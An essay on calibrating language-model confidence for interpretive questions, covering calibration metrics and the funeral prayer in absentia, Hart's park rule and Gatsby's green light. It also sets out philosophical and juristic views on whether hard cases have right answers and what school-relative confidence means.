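# Calibrated confidence about the meaning of scripture, law and art

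## What is calibration, and what does it need from the world?

Calibration is the match between how sure someone claims to be and how often they are right. If someone makes ten claims with 70% confidence in each and seven are right, they are well calibrated. If all ten are right, they were underconfident, and if only four are right, they were overconfident. Judging calibration takes a batch of claims. A single 70% claim that turns out false shows very little, because even a well-calibrated person should be wrong on three in ten such claims.

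Researchers care about the calibration of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask them questions whose answers they can't quickly check. With a trustworthy confidence score beside each answer, users would know when to look further. Many of the questions are about facts. Others are interpretive questions, which ask what a text or a work means, and their answers depend at least partly on the method or tradition of reading. For example, *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) notes that many users now go to language models for guidance on Islamic law and practice.

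### Scoring a confident answer

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, so that the answers at around 70% sit together, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of those gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, write it as

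$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 70%, seven of them right, and ten more at 90%, six of them right. The first bin has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.3. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

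Ten answers per bin are far too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated speaker who makes ten independent claims at 70% confidence will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, so small tests often show a gap between confidence and accuracy by luck alone.

A model can also have a perfect ECE when its confidence scores give the user no help in deciding which answers to trust. If it gets half of a quiz right, it can put 50% on every answer and have an ECE of zero. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. A method that always reported 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, the same as an oracle that knew which answers were right.

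The Brier score closes the loophole. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. In the simulation the oracle scored 0 and the constant 0.5 scored 0.25. Another method knew how hard each question was but ignored the answer given, and it did well on both measures, with an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17. That last result should worry anyone who hopes to use these scores on contested texts. A model could learn that a question is a hard one, put the same middling number on every rival reading of it, and still look respectable.

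The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Write $S(q,y)$ for the penalty on a report of $q$ when the outcome is $y$, and $p$ for the forecaster's true probability of being right. The rule is proper if, for every possible report $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(p,y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[S(q,y)]$$

For the Brier penalty, the right-hand side equals $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest when $q=p$. Someone who is 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. ECE gives no such guarantee, as the constant 0.5 shows.

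### Getting a number out of a model

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one. Researchers have three main ways to get a confidence from this process. The simplest is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence number together. The second is to use the token probabilities. Researchers can combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or they can have the model judge whether its answer is true and take the probability it gives to the word "True", a measure known as P(True). The third is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Xia and colleagues also list methods that need extra training, such as a second model that predicts when the first is right.

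Token probabilities attach to wording, so a model that could phrase one ruling in five ways will spread its probability over all five and look less sure than it is. Agreement between repeated answers can make a model look surer than it should, because a model can repeat a mistake very consistently. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods open to an outside user on 99 trivia questions, with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. It scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further answers scored 0.765 and 0.790. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further answers, and Sonnet repeated two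 of its eight.

Those figures are rough because they rest on so few errors, but the mechanism is plausible and also applies to interpretation. A model that gives one school's ruling four times out of four may only be reflecting which school's books were most common in its training data.

The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. Stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and it crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers. Good calibration on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. Xia and colleagues tested eleven models of roughly the GPT-4o generation and found that the ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.15 on a set of science questions and 0.61 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

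### The answer key

All of these scores require an answer key that shows which answers are right. ECE uses this information in its acc term and the Brier score uses it in $y_i$, while AUROC begins by sorting the answers into right and wrong. Baan and colleagues point out that the standard definition of perfect calibration assumes each prediction is either right or wrong, which does not hold when competent readers disagree.

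Even for trivia, making an accurate answer key takes work, and a mistake in the key can make a confident, correct answer look like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic marking had failed. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting such mistakes, along with one deletion, raised measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

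The researchers deleted a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. That is sensible for a trivia quiz, but doing the same with scripture, statutes and novels would remove a good part of the subject. Current studies mostly avoid such disputed questions. Meyer and colleagues state that their work does not cover subjective advice or creative writing, and Xia and colleagues state that theirs covers only fact-based questions in English. Evidence that a model is calibrated is therefore mostly evidence about questions with undisputed answers.

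### Three cases

The first case comes from Islamic law. Muslims normally pray over their dead with the body present, but the Prophet Muhammad is reported to have prayed for the Negus, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. Does the law therefore prescribe a funeral prayer when the body is absent? Atif and colleagues use this question as the sample item of FiqhQA, a test set that records the rulings of the four main Sunni schools of law. Abu Hanifa and Malik, after whom the Hanafi and Maliki schools are named, held that it does not, because praying for the absent Negus was a privilege of the Prophet alone. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founders of the other two schools, held that it does. They argued that two authentic reports establish the practice and that anyone who calls it a privilege must bring evidence. *When is it prescribed to offer the funeral prayer in absentia?*,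 a ruling on the fatwa website IslamQA, accepts the prayer only where nobody has yet prayed over the dead person, for example someone who died in a non-Muslim land.

The second case is a sign at a park gate that bans vehicles. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made up the rule for a lecture at Harvard in 1957. He thought it plainly forbade cars, but might or might not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart wanted to show that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones around it. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, disputed the idea of a clear core. He argued that if patriots wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, nobody could tell whether the ban applied to the truck without asking what the ban was for.

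The ambulance came into the argument later. In 2012 Judge Richard Posner asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park applies to an ambulance that enters to save a life. He raised the question in *Scalia's Legal Reasoning is Incoherent*, a review in The New Republic of a book by Justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. Garner replied in *How Nuanced is Justice Scalia's Judicial Philosophy?* that the ban does cover ambulances, but that a separate rule exempting emergency vehicles may override it. Posner answered that Scalia and Garner use principles outside the text whenever the text gives them a "dumb" result.

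The third case is the meaning of the green light in F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel *The Great Gatsby* (1925). The light shines at the end of the dock of Daisy Buchanan, whom Gatsby loves and has lost. A SparkNotes student guide, *What Does the Green Light Mean?*, connects it with the wealth that Gatsby hopes will win Daisy back. College Transitions' *What Does the Green Light Symbolize in the Great Gatsby?* (2023) lists the usual classroom answers, which are the American Dream, love and money. *Gatsby's Green Light as a Traffic Signal* (Takeuchi, 2016) compares it with the traffic towers that New York put up on Fifth Avenue in 1920, as part of a reading in which moving and stopping vehicles drive the whole plot.

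### Four reasons for doubt

A model might put 70% on an answer to any of these. It could have very different reasons for holding back the other 30%.

One kind of doubt comes from missing knowledge, where the answer is on record but the model doesn't have it or only half remembers it. For example, a model may not know what Maliki jurists hold about prayer for the absent dead. IslamQA quotes one of them, al-Khurshi, to the effect that the prayer for the Negus applied only to the Prophet. A model may also not know whether the town has an ordinance exempting emergency vehicles, which a clerk could find out. Facts matter to the green light too. Takeuchi cites the historian Sarah Churchwell, who found New Yorkers complaining to the newspapers in the 1920s that a green light on a tower meant stop. A reader who assumes that green has always meant go is missing a fact that bears on the traffic reading.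 Standard calibration tests are built for this kind of doubt, and 70% confidence makes sense here.

A reader can know every relevant fact and still be unsure which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Garner observes that some dictionary definitions of "vehicle" would include baby carriages and remote-controlled model cars, and prefers common usage for that reason. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, found that dictionary definitions tend to lead interpreters to broad readings of a word, while data on common usage lead them to typical examples. The question put to the model can be ambiguous too. "Does the ban apply to an ambulance?" may mean whether an ambulance falls under the words on the sign, or whether its driver has broken the law. Garner answers yes to the first and quite possibly no to the second, so a model that followed him could honestly report 95% or 10% depending on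 how it interpreted the question. The word "prescribed" is also ambiguous in the funeral case. According to SeekersGuidance's *Is the Funeral Prayer On One Who Is Absent (Janazat ul-Ghaib) Valid?*, the Shafi'i school recommends the prayer and the Hanbali school permits it, which are different grades of approval. This kind of doubt usually goes away once someone says which sense they mean.

Disagreement also arises between schools, which are groups of interpreters with shared sources, methods and authorities. The term fits American textualists as well as Hanafi jurists. Hanafis and Shafi'is agree that the Prophet prayed for the Negus but disagree about what follows from it, in particular about who has to prove that an act of the Prophet was an exception. More reading will not settle that for a neutral observer. Within a school, though, there may be no doubt at all, so a Shafi'i and a Maliki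 can each be nearly certain of opposite answers. *Irsyad al-Fatwa Series 484*, a Malaysian fatwa from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, quotes the medieval Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, who permits the prayer whether the dead person's town is near or far and adds that nobody in the school disputes this.

Finally, the question may have no correct answer, which philosophers call indeterminacy. The green light is the most likely example of the three. College Transitions remarks that none of the classroom readings is exactly wrong, and the symbol's meaning changes within the novel. In a passage that Crossref-it.info quotes, the narrator supposes that for Gatsby the light's "colossal significance" had vanished forever. If the book supports several meanings at once, there is no one true meaning to find. The same may be true of law in Hart's penumbra. Schauer reports that, for Hart, a judge in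 the penumbra uses discretion and acts rather like a legislator. If that is right, then before the judge rules on roller skates, there may be nothing for a forecaster to be right about except the ruling itself. Al-Nawawi, by contrast, plainly thought the funeral question had an answer. In the passage that IslamQA quotes, he argues that the other side has no valid reply to the report about the Negus.

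A reader can't tell from a bare number which of these doubts produced it. Suppose a model says it is 70% sure that Islamic law prescribes the prayer for the absent. The 70% cannot be the share of the four Sunni schools in favour, because they split two against two. It might be the chance that the model has remembered the Shafi'i ruling correctly, though then it should have named the Shafi'is. It might be a guess at how many Muslims would agree, or a judgement that al-Nawawi has the stronger argument. Each of these would need a different answer key, and for the last it is hard to say who could write one. It is just as unclear what a 70% would measure in the cases of the park gate and Daisy's dock.

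## Is there a right answer to be uncertain about?

Assigning 70% confidence to a reading assumes that something could make the reading right or wrong. Legal philosophers and religious scholars disagree about whether anything does in hard cases, and each view implies a different way of treating that 70%.

### Hart and the choice at the edge of a rule

Hart explained the penumbra around the park rule in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He called it the "open texture" of general language and traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. Suppose a child brings a toy car with an electric motor into the park. The lawmakers had decided that quiet mattered more than letting in cars and buses. Because they never thought of toy cars, they hadn't decided whether quiet mattered more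 than children's fun, so there is no such decision for further study to find.

The judge therefore has to choose. Hart thought the choice need not be arbitrary, because the judge can ask whether the toy car is close enough to the plain cases in the ways that matter, and can defend the answer. But the ruling makes the rule more definite. Some legal standards leave much more room for choice. If a legislature tells an agency to make an industry charge a "fair rate", anyone can rule out the extremes, but Hart saw no uniquely correct answer in between, only reasonable compromises.

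Hart still thought that judges can get the law wrong. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's word is final, but the scorer can misapply the scoring rule, and a player who states the score is applying that rule, not predicting the scorer. If the only rule were the scorer's discretion, a player could only predict what the scorer would decide. Hart thought that law mostly resembles the ordinary game, but that where the texture is open, people can only predict how courts will decide. On his view, "the ban covers cars" can be right even if a court rules otherwise, but 70% confidence in "the ban covers roller skates" is at best a forecast of a ruling.

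As Schauer points out, Fuller aimed his army truck example only at the core, so it does not undermine this account of the penumbra. If Fuller was right, even high confidence about the easy cases depends on a method of reading.

### Dworkin and the better argument

The best-known opponent of Hart's view was Ronald Dworkin. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious. Few of the legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split. Dworkin argued that the question may well still have a right answer. Lawyers treat a contract as either valid or not valid, just as historians assume that Richard III either murdered the princes or didn't. Historians' doubt about whether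 he did it isn't evidence that there is no fact.

On Dworkin's theory, a legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for it than for its opposite. He judges justifications on fit, which is roughly how much of the settled law someone who held the justification would have enacted, and on political morality, which is how well it captures the rights that people really have. He expected ties on fit to be "so rare as to be exotic" because a modern legal system contains so much settled law, and he thought political morality made a case with no right answer even less likely.

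Dworkin also described a literary game that fits the questions about novels. A group of readers debates facts about David Copperfield that Dickens left out. They may assert a claim if it explains David's actions, words and thoughts better than its denial does. They could argue seriously about whether David had a sexual relationship with his friend Steerforth, and one side could have the better case without being able to prove it. If someone asked whether David had type A blood, nothing in the book would help, and the players should say that neither answer is true. So Dworkin did accept that some questions have no answer, and he expected them where the text gives little information and has no bearing on the question.

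By that test, the question of what the green light means in *The Great Gatsby* is more like the one about Steerforth than the one about blood type. Fitzgerald gives readers plenty to argue from, even if they set aside what he intended. But Dworkin's game consists of yes-or-no questions, and a critic who thinks the light has several meanings at once isn't trying to pick one correct meaning.

### "No right answer" needs an argument too

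Dworkin (1996) argued in *Objectivity and Truth* that "there is no right answer" is a bigger claim than "I'm uncertain", though people often treat it as the modest thing to say. Someone who has looked at both sides of a question and finds neither stronger can say "I'm uncertain" without giving any further reason. Someone who says there is no right answer rules out every answer on offer, and so needs a reason to believe that nothing could favour one side over the other. That reason has to come from within the subject, which means a legal reason in law and an aesthetic one in art.

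Dworkin thought Picasso was a greater artist than Braque. But he thought that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was greater than the other, and that they weren't exactly equal either. He argued that an artist's achievement is a response to a tradition, so only rough comparisons make sense across traditions. He admitted that he couldn't prove this and might change his mind. His claim of indeterminacy was itself an opinion about art, and it was no more the default than any other opinion on the question.

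The difference also affects what people should do. Dworkin cites the Catholic Church's argument that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should still oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if the fetus is one. That argument doesn't work on someone convinced that the question has no right answer, since that person sees no risk of being wrong about it. For the same reason, a chatbot that replies "there's no right answer" when it doesn't know is giving bad advice, because it gives the user a reason to stop looking.

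Dworkin's logic seems right, but it does little to refute critics who have an argument for indeterminacy. He conceded that the simpler versions of legal positivism, the view that law depends on social facts such as enactments and rulings, provide such an argument. If only past official decisions count as legal reasons, and no official has ever decided about toy cars, then the law has no answer about toy cars. His objection was to scholars who reject positivism but still infer from disagreement among lawyers that there is no right answer.

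Hart replied that principles don't always fill the gaps. He agreed that judges look for principles in the existing law and reason from them by analogy. But different principles can support competing analogies, and unless the law also contains higher principles that rank them, the judge still has to choose.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter made the indeterminacy claim more precise. In *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995), he defines the law as indeterminate on a point when the "class of legal reasons" is not enough to justify only one outcome. That class contains the legitimate sources of law, the legitimate ways of deriving rules from them and of picking out the relevant facts, and the reasoning that leads from rules and facts to a decision. A critic can try to show that the law is indeterminate in a particular case. In 1950, for example, the American legal realist Karl Llewellyn published a list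 of canons of statutory interpretation arranged in opposing pairs. If courts accept both canons in a pair and have no accepted way to choose between them, the critic has a positive legal argument of the kind Dworkin demanded.

Leiter (2009), in *Objectivity, Morality, and Adjudication*, finds a "strange predicament" in Dworkin's position. Dworkin held that most hard cases have right answers and that judges must use moral argument to discover them, so the legal answer can be no more secure than the moral one. Dworkin himself wrote in 1978 that a moral sceptic will think political morality can't break a tie, whereas an old-fashioned utilitarian will find it incredible that two theories could tie at all. The claim that hard cases almost always have right answers therefore depends on a view of morality that many lawyers don't share.

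Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, Hercules, doesn't need to persuade anybody, because right answers are right however few people believe in them. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (2013), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, grants that this may be true in theory but calls it largely beside the point. Even if Dworkin was right, anyone testing a model's calibration has a practical problem, because there is no real Hercules to supply the correct answers.

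Legal materials can exclude some answers without settling on one. In *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum (1987) calls the law determinate in a case if exactly one result is consistent with the legal materials, indeterminate if every imaginable result is, and underdeterminate if some results are and others aren't. The penumbra of the park rule looks underdeterminate. The materials may leave open whether roller skates may enter, but they exclude the reading that the sign bans only lorries. A model could be 99% sure that one reading is wrong and have no basis for choosing among the rest. A single middling confidence number would hide how confidently the model can exclude that reading.

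### One right jurist or many

Muslim jurists had this argument centuries before Hart. It concerned *ijtihad*, the effort of a qualified jurist to reach a ruling where no text settles the question. One camp, the *mukhatti'a*, held that God has a single ruling on each such question, so the jurist who finds it is right and the others are wrong but excused. The other camp, the *musawwiba*, held that every qualified jurist who makes the full effort is right. Both camps agreed that only one answer is correct on matters that definitive texts settle, such as the duty to perform the five daily prayers.

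The *mukhatti'a* cited a report in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim. In it, the Prophet says that a judge who strives and reaches the correct ruling earns two rewards, and one who strives and errs earns one. They argued that a sincere judge can err only if there is a correct ruling to reach.

The theologian and Shafi'i jurist al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, took the other side in *al-Mustasfa*, his book on legal theory. He argued that where no definitive text exists, God has not fixed a ruling in advance and requires jurists to follow the view that seems most probable to them after a full effort. He explained the report about the judge with the example of a judge who tries to return property to its owner but gives it to the wrong person. The judge has missed what he was looking for, but he has still done what God obliged him to do.

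Travellers who can't see Mecca were a standard comparison. Two of them work out different directions for prayer, and each must face the way the evidence seems to point. The *mukhatti'a* stress that the Kaaba is in one place, so at least one traveller is facing the wrong way, although the prayer still counts. For the *musawwiba*, the duty is to face the direction one judges best, and both travellers have done so. On the first view, Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i cannot both have found God's ruling on the funeral prayer for the absent, whereas on al-Ghazali's view both can be right.

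Al-Ghazali's opponents objected that a search has to be for something. If God has no ruling on the question, it is unclear what the jurist's "most probable" view is about. Some of the *musawwiba* replied that although God had issued no ruling, there was one He would have issued if He had issued any, and jurists should aim at that. The dispute matters for calibration because a probability also has to be about something. The reply provides this, but accepting it means accepting most of the *mukhatti'a* position.

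The Talmud gives a different account of how two opposed rulings can both be right. Eruvin 13b describes a three-year dispute between the schools of Hillel and Shammai, each of which insisted that the law agreed with it. A heavenly voice then announced that "these and these" are the words of the living God, and that the law follows the school of Hillel. According to the passage, Hillel's school won because its members were gentle and humble, and taught the other school's opinions as well as their own, even putting the other school's first.

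Later commentators tried to work out how opposites could both be God's words. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, suggested in a note on another tractate that in some disputes each side's reason holds in different circumstances. The Ritva, a Spanish rabbi of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, passed on a tradition from the rabbis of France that God showed Moses forty-nine grounds for forbidding and forty-nine for permitting on every matter, and left the decision to the sages of each generation. That resembles underdeterminate law that also gives someone the power to settle the question. A reader who accepts the passage can be certain that Shammai's rulings are the words of God and also that Jews should not follow them in practice, so a single probability for "Shammai was right" would conflate two different claims.

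### Truth that depends on the assessor

The philosopher John MacFarlane offers another way for both sides to be right. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), he argues that the truth of some claims depends on the standards of whoever is assessing them. Adults who called fish sticks tasty as children but no longer like them say "I was wrong about that". If "tasty" just meant "tasty to me now", the child's remark would still be true and the adult would have nothing to take back. He explains this by saying that the remark was true by the child's tastes but is false by the adult's, and that the adult properly judges it by his current tastes.

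MacFarlane's examples include taste, knowledge and the future, and applying his idea to religious law is a further step. "Islamic law prescribes the funeral prayer for the absent" would then be true as a Shafi'i assesses it and false as a Maliki does. This isn't a neutral way to treat the schools. The *mukhatti'a* would reject it, because for them God's ruling doesn't change with the person assessing it. It also differs from the view of al-Ghazali, who tied correctness to the jurist who made the effort, so that a Maliki can agree that the Shafi'i jurist was right to rule as he did.

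### What happens to the number

If a question has one right answer but nobody is sure what it is, ordinary probability applies. Confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 100%, so 70% that the law prescribes the prayer means 30% that it doesn't. Dworkin's theory implies this for nearly all legal questions, and the *mukhatti'a* position implies it for religious ones. For a relativist like MacFarlane, 70% is incomplete until someone names a standard. A model might assign 97% to the claim being true by Shafi'i standards and 5% to its being true by Maliki ones. These figures needn't add up to any particular total, because each is relative to a different standard.

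Known indeterminacy is harder to put into numbers. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field (2000) considers words whose users never drew a distinction that later turned out to matter. His example is "heavier than" before Newton, when nobody had yet separated mass from weight, which go together on the Earth's surface. A rock on the Moon could have more mass than a rock on Earth but weigh less, and Field thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether it would be "heavier" in the old sense. Old statutes and scriptures must contain many words like this.

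Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, disagrees. He holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we can't know where they are. His argument starts from the truism that Joe is either rich or not rich. Either way, there is a fact about whether he is rich. If Williamson is right, cases in the penumbra have answers we can't know, and our confidence that Joe is rich and our confidence that he isn't should still add up to 1.

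Field keeps the truism and gives up the assumption that confidence in the two sides must add up to 1. Write $DA$ for "it is determinate that $A$". He starts with an ordinary probability function $P$, which he treats only as a tool for the calculation, and sets the degree of belief in $A$ at

$$Q(A)=P(DA)$$

It follows that

$$Q(A)+Q(\neg A)=1-P(\neg DA\wedge\neg D\neg A)$$

where the last term is the probability that $A$ is indeterminate. Suppose a lawyer puts 0.2 on the park rule determinately covering roller skates, 0.1 on its determinately not covering them, and 0.7 on the law leaving the matter open. Her confidence should then be 0.2 that the rule covers skates and 0.1 that it doesn't. If she became certain that the law left the matter open, both would fall to zero. She would still be certain that the rule either covers skates or doesn't, because logic guarantees that statement as a whole.

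Field argues that a 50-50 split is the wrong attitude to a question with no determinate answer, because even speculating about such a question is misguided. Someone who is 50-50 about a coin, by contrast, wonders which way it landed. He imagines two mathematicians considering how many real numbers there are, which the usual axioms of set theory leave open. The one whose confidence in the rival answers adds up to 1 will worry about which is true and look for evidence. The other, whose confidence doesn't add up to 1, will see no point in looking and will think each possibility worth developing.

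If a model's probabilities for the two sides add up to less than 1, the shortfall measures its belief that the question has no right answer. Dworkin's point is that this belief needs its own argument. A model that only finds the arguments balanced should therefore give each side about 50%. It should give both sides low probabilities only if it has a reason to think the question has no answer, such as Hart's point about aims that nobody ever settled.

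Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, show why many philosophers resist the low numbers. They begin with a principle that sounds harmless, which is that anyone certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. Now suppose someone learns that $A$ is true. She becomes certain of $A$, so by the principle she also becomes certain of $DA$. But if learning $A$ would make her certain of $DA$, then her confidence in $DA$ beforehand must have been at least as high as her confidence in $A$. In symbols, with $\mathrm{Cr}$ for her confidence,

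$$\mathrm{Cr}(A\mid A)=1\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Cr}(DA\mid A)=1\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{Cr}(DA)\ge\mathrm{Cr}(A)$$

If she is sure that $A$ is indeterminate, her confidence in $DA$ is zero, so her confidence in $A$ must also be zero. Field's formula gives the same result, but Santorio and Williams find it very hard to believe. Some philosophers think claims about the future are indeterminate until the time comes. On that view, a traveller would have to reject outright the claim that she will catch her train this afternoon, even though the sensible attitude is uncertainty. Santorio and Williams conclude that one of the premises probably has to be rejected, and they suspect the standard rules for updating beliefs.

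The objection is strong for forecasts but weaker for claims about what a text already means. A lawyer who thinks the law is silent on skates may reasonably give a 60% chance that the next court will ban them, and telling her to say zero would be absurd. But if Hart is right about the penumbra, low confidence seems correct both in the claim that the rule already covers skates and in the claim that it doesn't. This doesn't conflict with the 60%, which is about what the court will do.

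Field's numbers need careful presentation. A user who hears only "20% that the rule covers skates" will conclude that skates are probably allowed, although the lawyer is only 10% confident that the rule doesn't cover them. Field mentions that one could instead give a range, from the confidence in a claim to 1 minus the confidence in its denial. For the skates, that range is 0.2 to 0.9, which at least doesn't mislead.

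The usual scoring methods penalise such answers. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors on the two claims, so lower is better. If the answer key has the rule covering skates, the lawyer's 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.65, while a conventional 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.41. If the key has the rule not covering them, the scores are 0.85 and 0.61. The lawyer does better only if the key can mark both claims as not true, when she scores 0.05 against 0.51. A test whose key always marks one claim as true will therefore favour models that treat every question as having an answer.

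## What does it mean to be confident relative to a school of thought?

Many of these difficulties shrink when the question names a school. Muslims have disagreed for over a thousand years about whether God's law prescribes a funeral prayer for the absent, but a librarian could look up whether the Shafi'i school prescribes it. School-relative confidence is how sure someone is that a claim is correct by the standards of a named school, and an outsider can have as much of it as a member.

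### Describing a law one doesn't accept

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined an Orthodox Jew who knows little rabbinical law and asks a Catholic friend, an expert in it, what he should do. Both understand that the friend's answer describes what Jewish law requires, not what the friend himself thinks anyone should do. Raz called such remarks detached statements. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses this case and two others from Raz. In one, a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend not to eat a dish, and in the other, a lawyer tells a client to pay £80 in income tax.

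It is tempting to read the Catholic as saying "if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do this". McBride rejects that reading because it would let people create real obligations just by forming intentions. By the same logic, anyone who intended to be a serial killer would have a duty to murder several people. McBride's solution is to apply the "ought" to the whole conditional. With $I$ for the intention, $A$ for the act and $O$ for "you ought to see to it that", the two readings are

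$$I\rightarrow O(A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad O(I\rightarrow A)$$

Someone can satisfy the version on the right either by doing the act or by giving up the intention. The Jewish friend might find the requirement so objectionable that he reconsiders his faith. A chatbot that reports what Shafi'i law recommends leaves its user the same choice.

McBride holds that the truth of the Catholic's advice depends partly on a descriptive fact about what rabbinical law requires. Swaminathan goes further in *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment*, arguing that Raz's examples aren't normative statements at all, because their "ought" is relative to a set of norms or has no normative force. Saying "Jewish law forbids this, but I don't accept Jewish law" isn't paradoxical, as it would be to make a moral statement and disavow it at the same time. We can test calibration without settling this dispute, because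 on both accounts the Catholic's claim can be right or wrong, and so can a language model's claims of the same kind.

Detached statements also differ from external ones, which report that a group accepts a rule (Carpentier, *Legal Statements*). "Most Muslims in Jakarta accept the prayer for the absent" is external, and checking it would take a survey. The statement "Shafi'i law prescribes it" is detached, so one can check it by reading Shafi'i law books.

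Readers do something similar with novels. "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" seems true although he never existed. One suggestion, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the sentence is short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective". A reader can be nearly certain of the longer sentence and equally certain that Holmes never lived.

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposes what would make the longer sentence true. He considers possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it is true in the worlds of this kind that are most like ours. Alternatively, we can compare them with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. Suppose a character catches malaria beside a marsh in an old novel, written when everyone blamed the disease on bad air. A mosquito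 bit him if we use our world for the comparison, but the air made him ill if we use the world the first readers believed in.

"According to the Shafi'i school" works in much the same way and leaves the same choice open. Classical Shafi'i jurists put the longest possible pregnancy at four years and used that limit in disputes about paternity. If we combine the school's principles with what medieval jurists believed about pregnancy, the school holds that a man who died three years before a birth can be the father. If we combine them with modern medicine, it doesn't. The comparison with fiction has limits, because Shafi'i jurists believe they are describing God's actual law and they still issue rulings, whereas Conan Doyle's stories are complete.

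### Five different quantities

Naming the school still leaves several things that "90% sure" could be about.

| Quantity | Example from the funeral case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution: does the school hold the claim? | The Shafi'i school prescribes the prayer for the absent | Read the school's recognised books |
| Firmness: how strongly or unanimously does it hold the claim? | No Shafi'i jurist disputes it | Survey its books and jurists |
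| Extension: does the claim follow from its methods on a question it hasn't settled? | Someone who joins a funeral by video link counts as present | Argue it out within the school, or wait for rulings |
| Application: does the school apply to this asker? | The person asking follows the Shafi'i school | Usually, ask them |
| Correctness: is the school right? | God's law prescribes the prayer | No test that all the schools accept |

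Attribution and firmness, and usually application, are matters of fact about what people have written and taught, even when the facts are hard to find out. Extension is partly a matter of fact, and correctness is what the schools themselves are arguing about.

Firmness, meaning how settled a view is within a school, is easy to confuse with the confidence of whoever is describing the school, because both come in degrees. A model could assign a 99% probability to the claim that a school's jurists split 60 to 40 on some question, or only a 60% probability to the claim that they are unanimous. If its answer is "60%" in both cases, the user can't tell a well-documented disagreement from the model's poor recall. Lawyers and religious scholars have older vocabularies for firmness that don't use percentages.

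To extend a school's teaching to a new case, a model has to reason as a trained member of the school would. The medieval manuals don't cover video links, so a model would have to work out what "present" means in them and what purpose the requirement serves. Its prediction of what Shafi'i jurists will say can be checked once they answer. Asking whether the answer follows from the school's methods raises the dispute between Hart and Dworkin again, on a smaller scale.

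In art, a claim about a school's reading is nearly always a prediction of how someone with that training would argue. A Marxist critic would probably connect Gatsby's green light with money and class, but there is no standard reference work of Marxist rulings on *The Great Gatsby* to check. A model should usually be less sure of such a claim than of a ruling that every Shafi'i manual contains.

Atif and colleagues built FiqhQA from the schools' established rulings and left out fatwas because they are more specific and depend more on context. A model could attribute every ruling in the set to the right school and still apply the wrong one to a particular person. In the park example, the equivalent mistake is quoting another town's ordinance. Muslim scholars also disagree about whether a person must follow a single school. Some expect lay people to keep to one, while others let them ask any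 qualified jurist.

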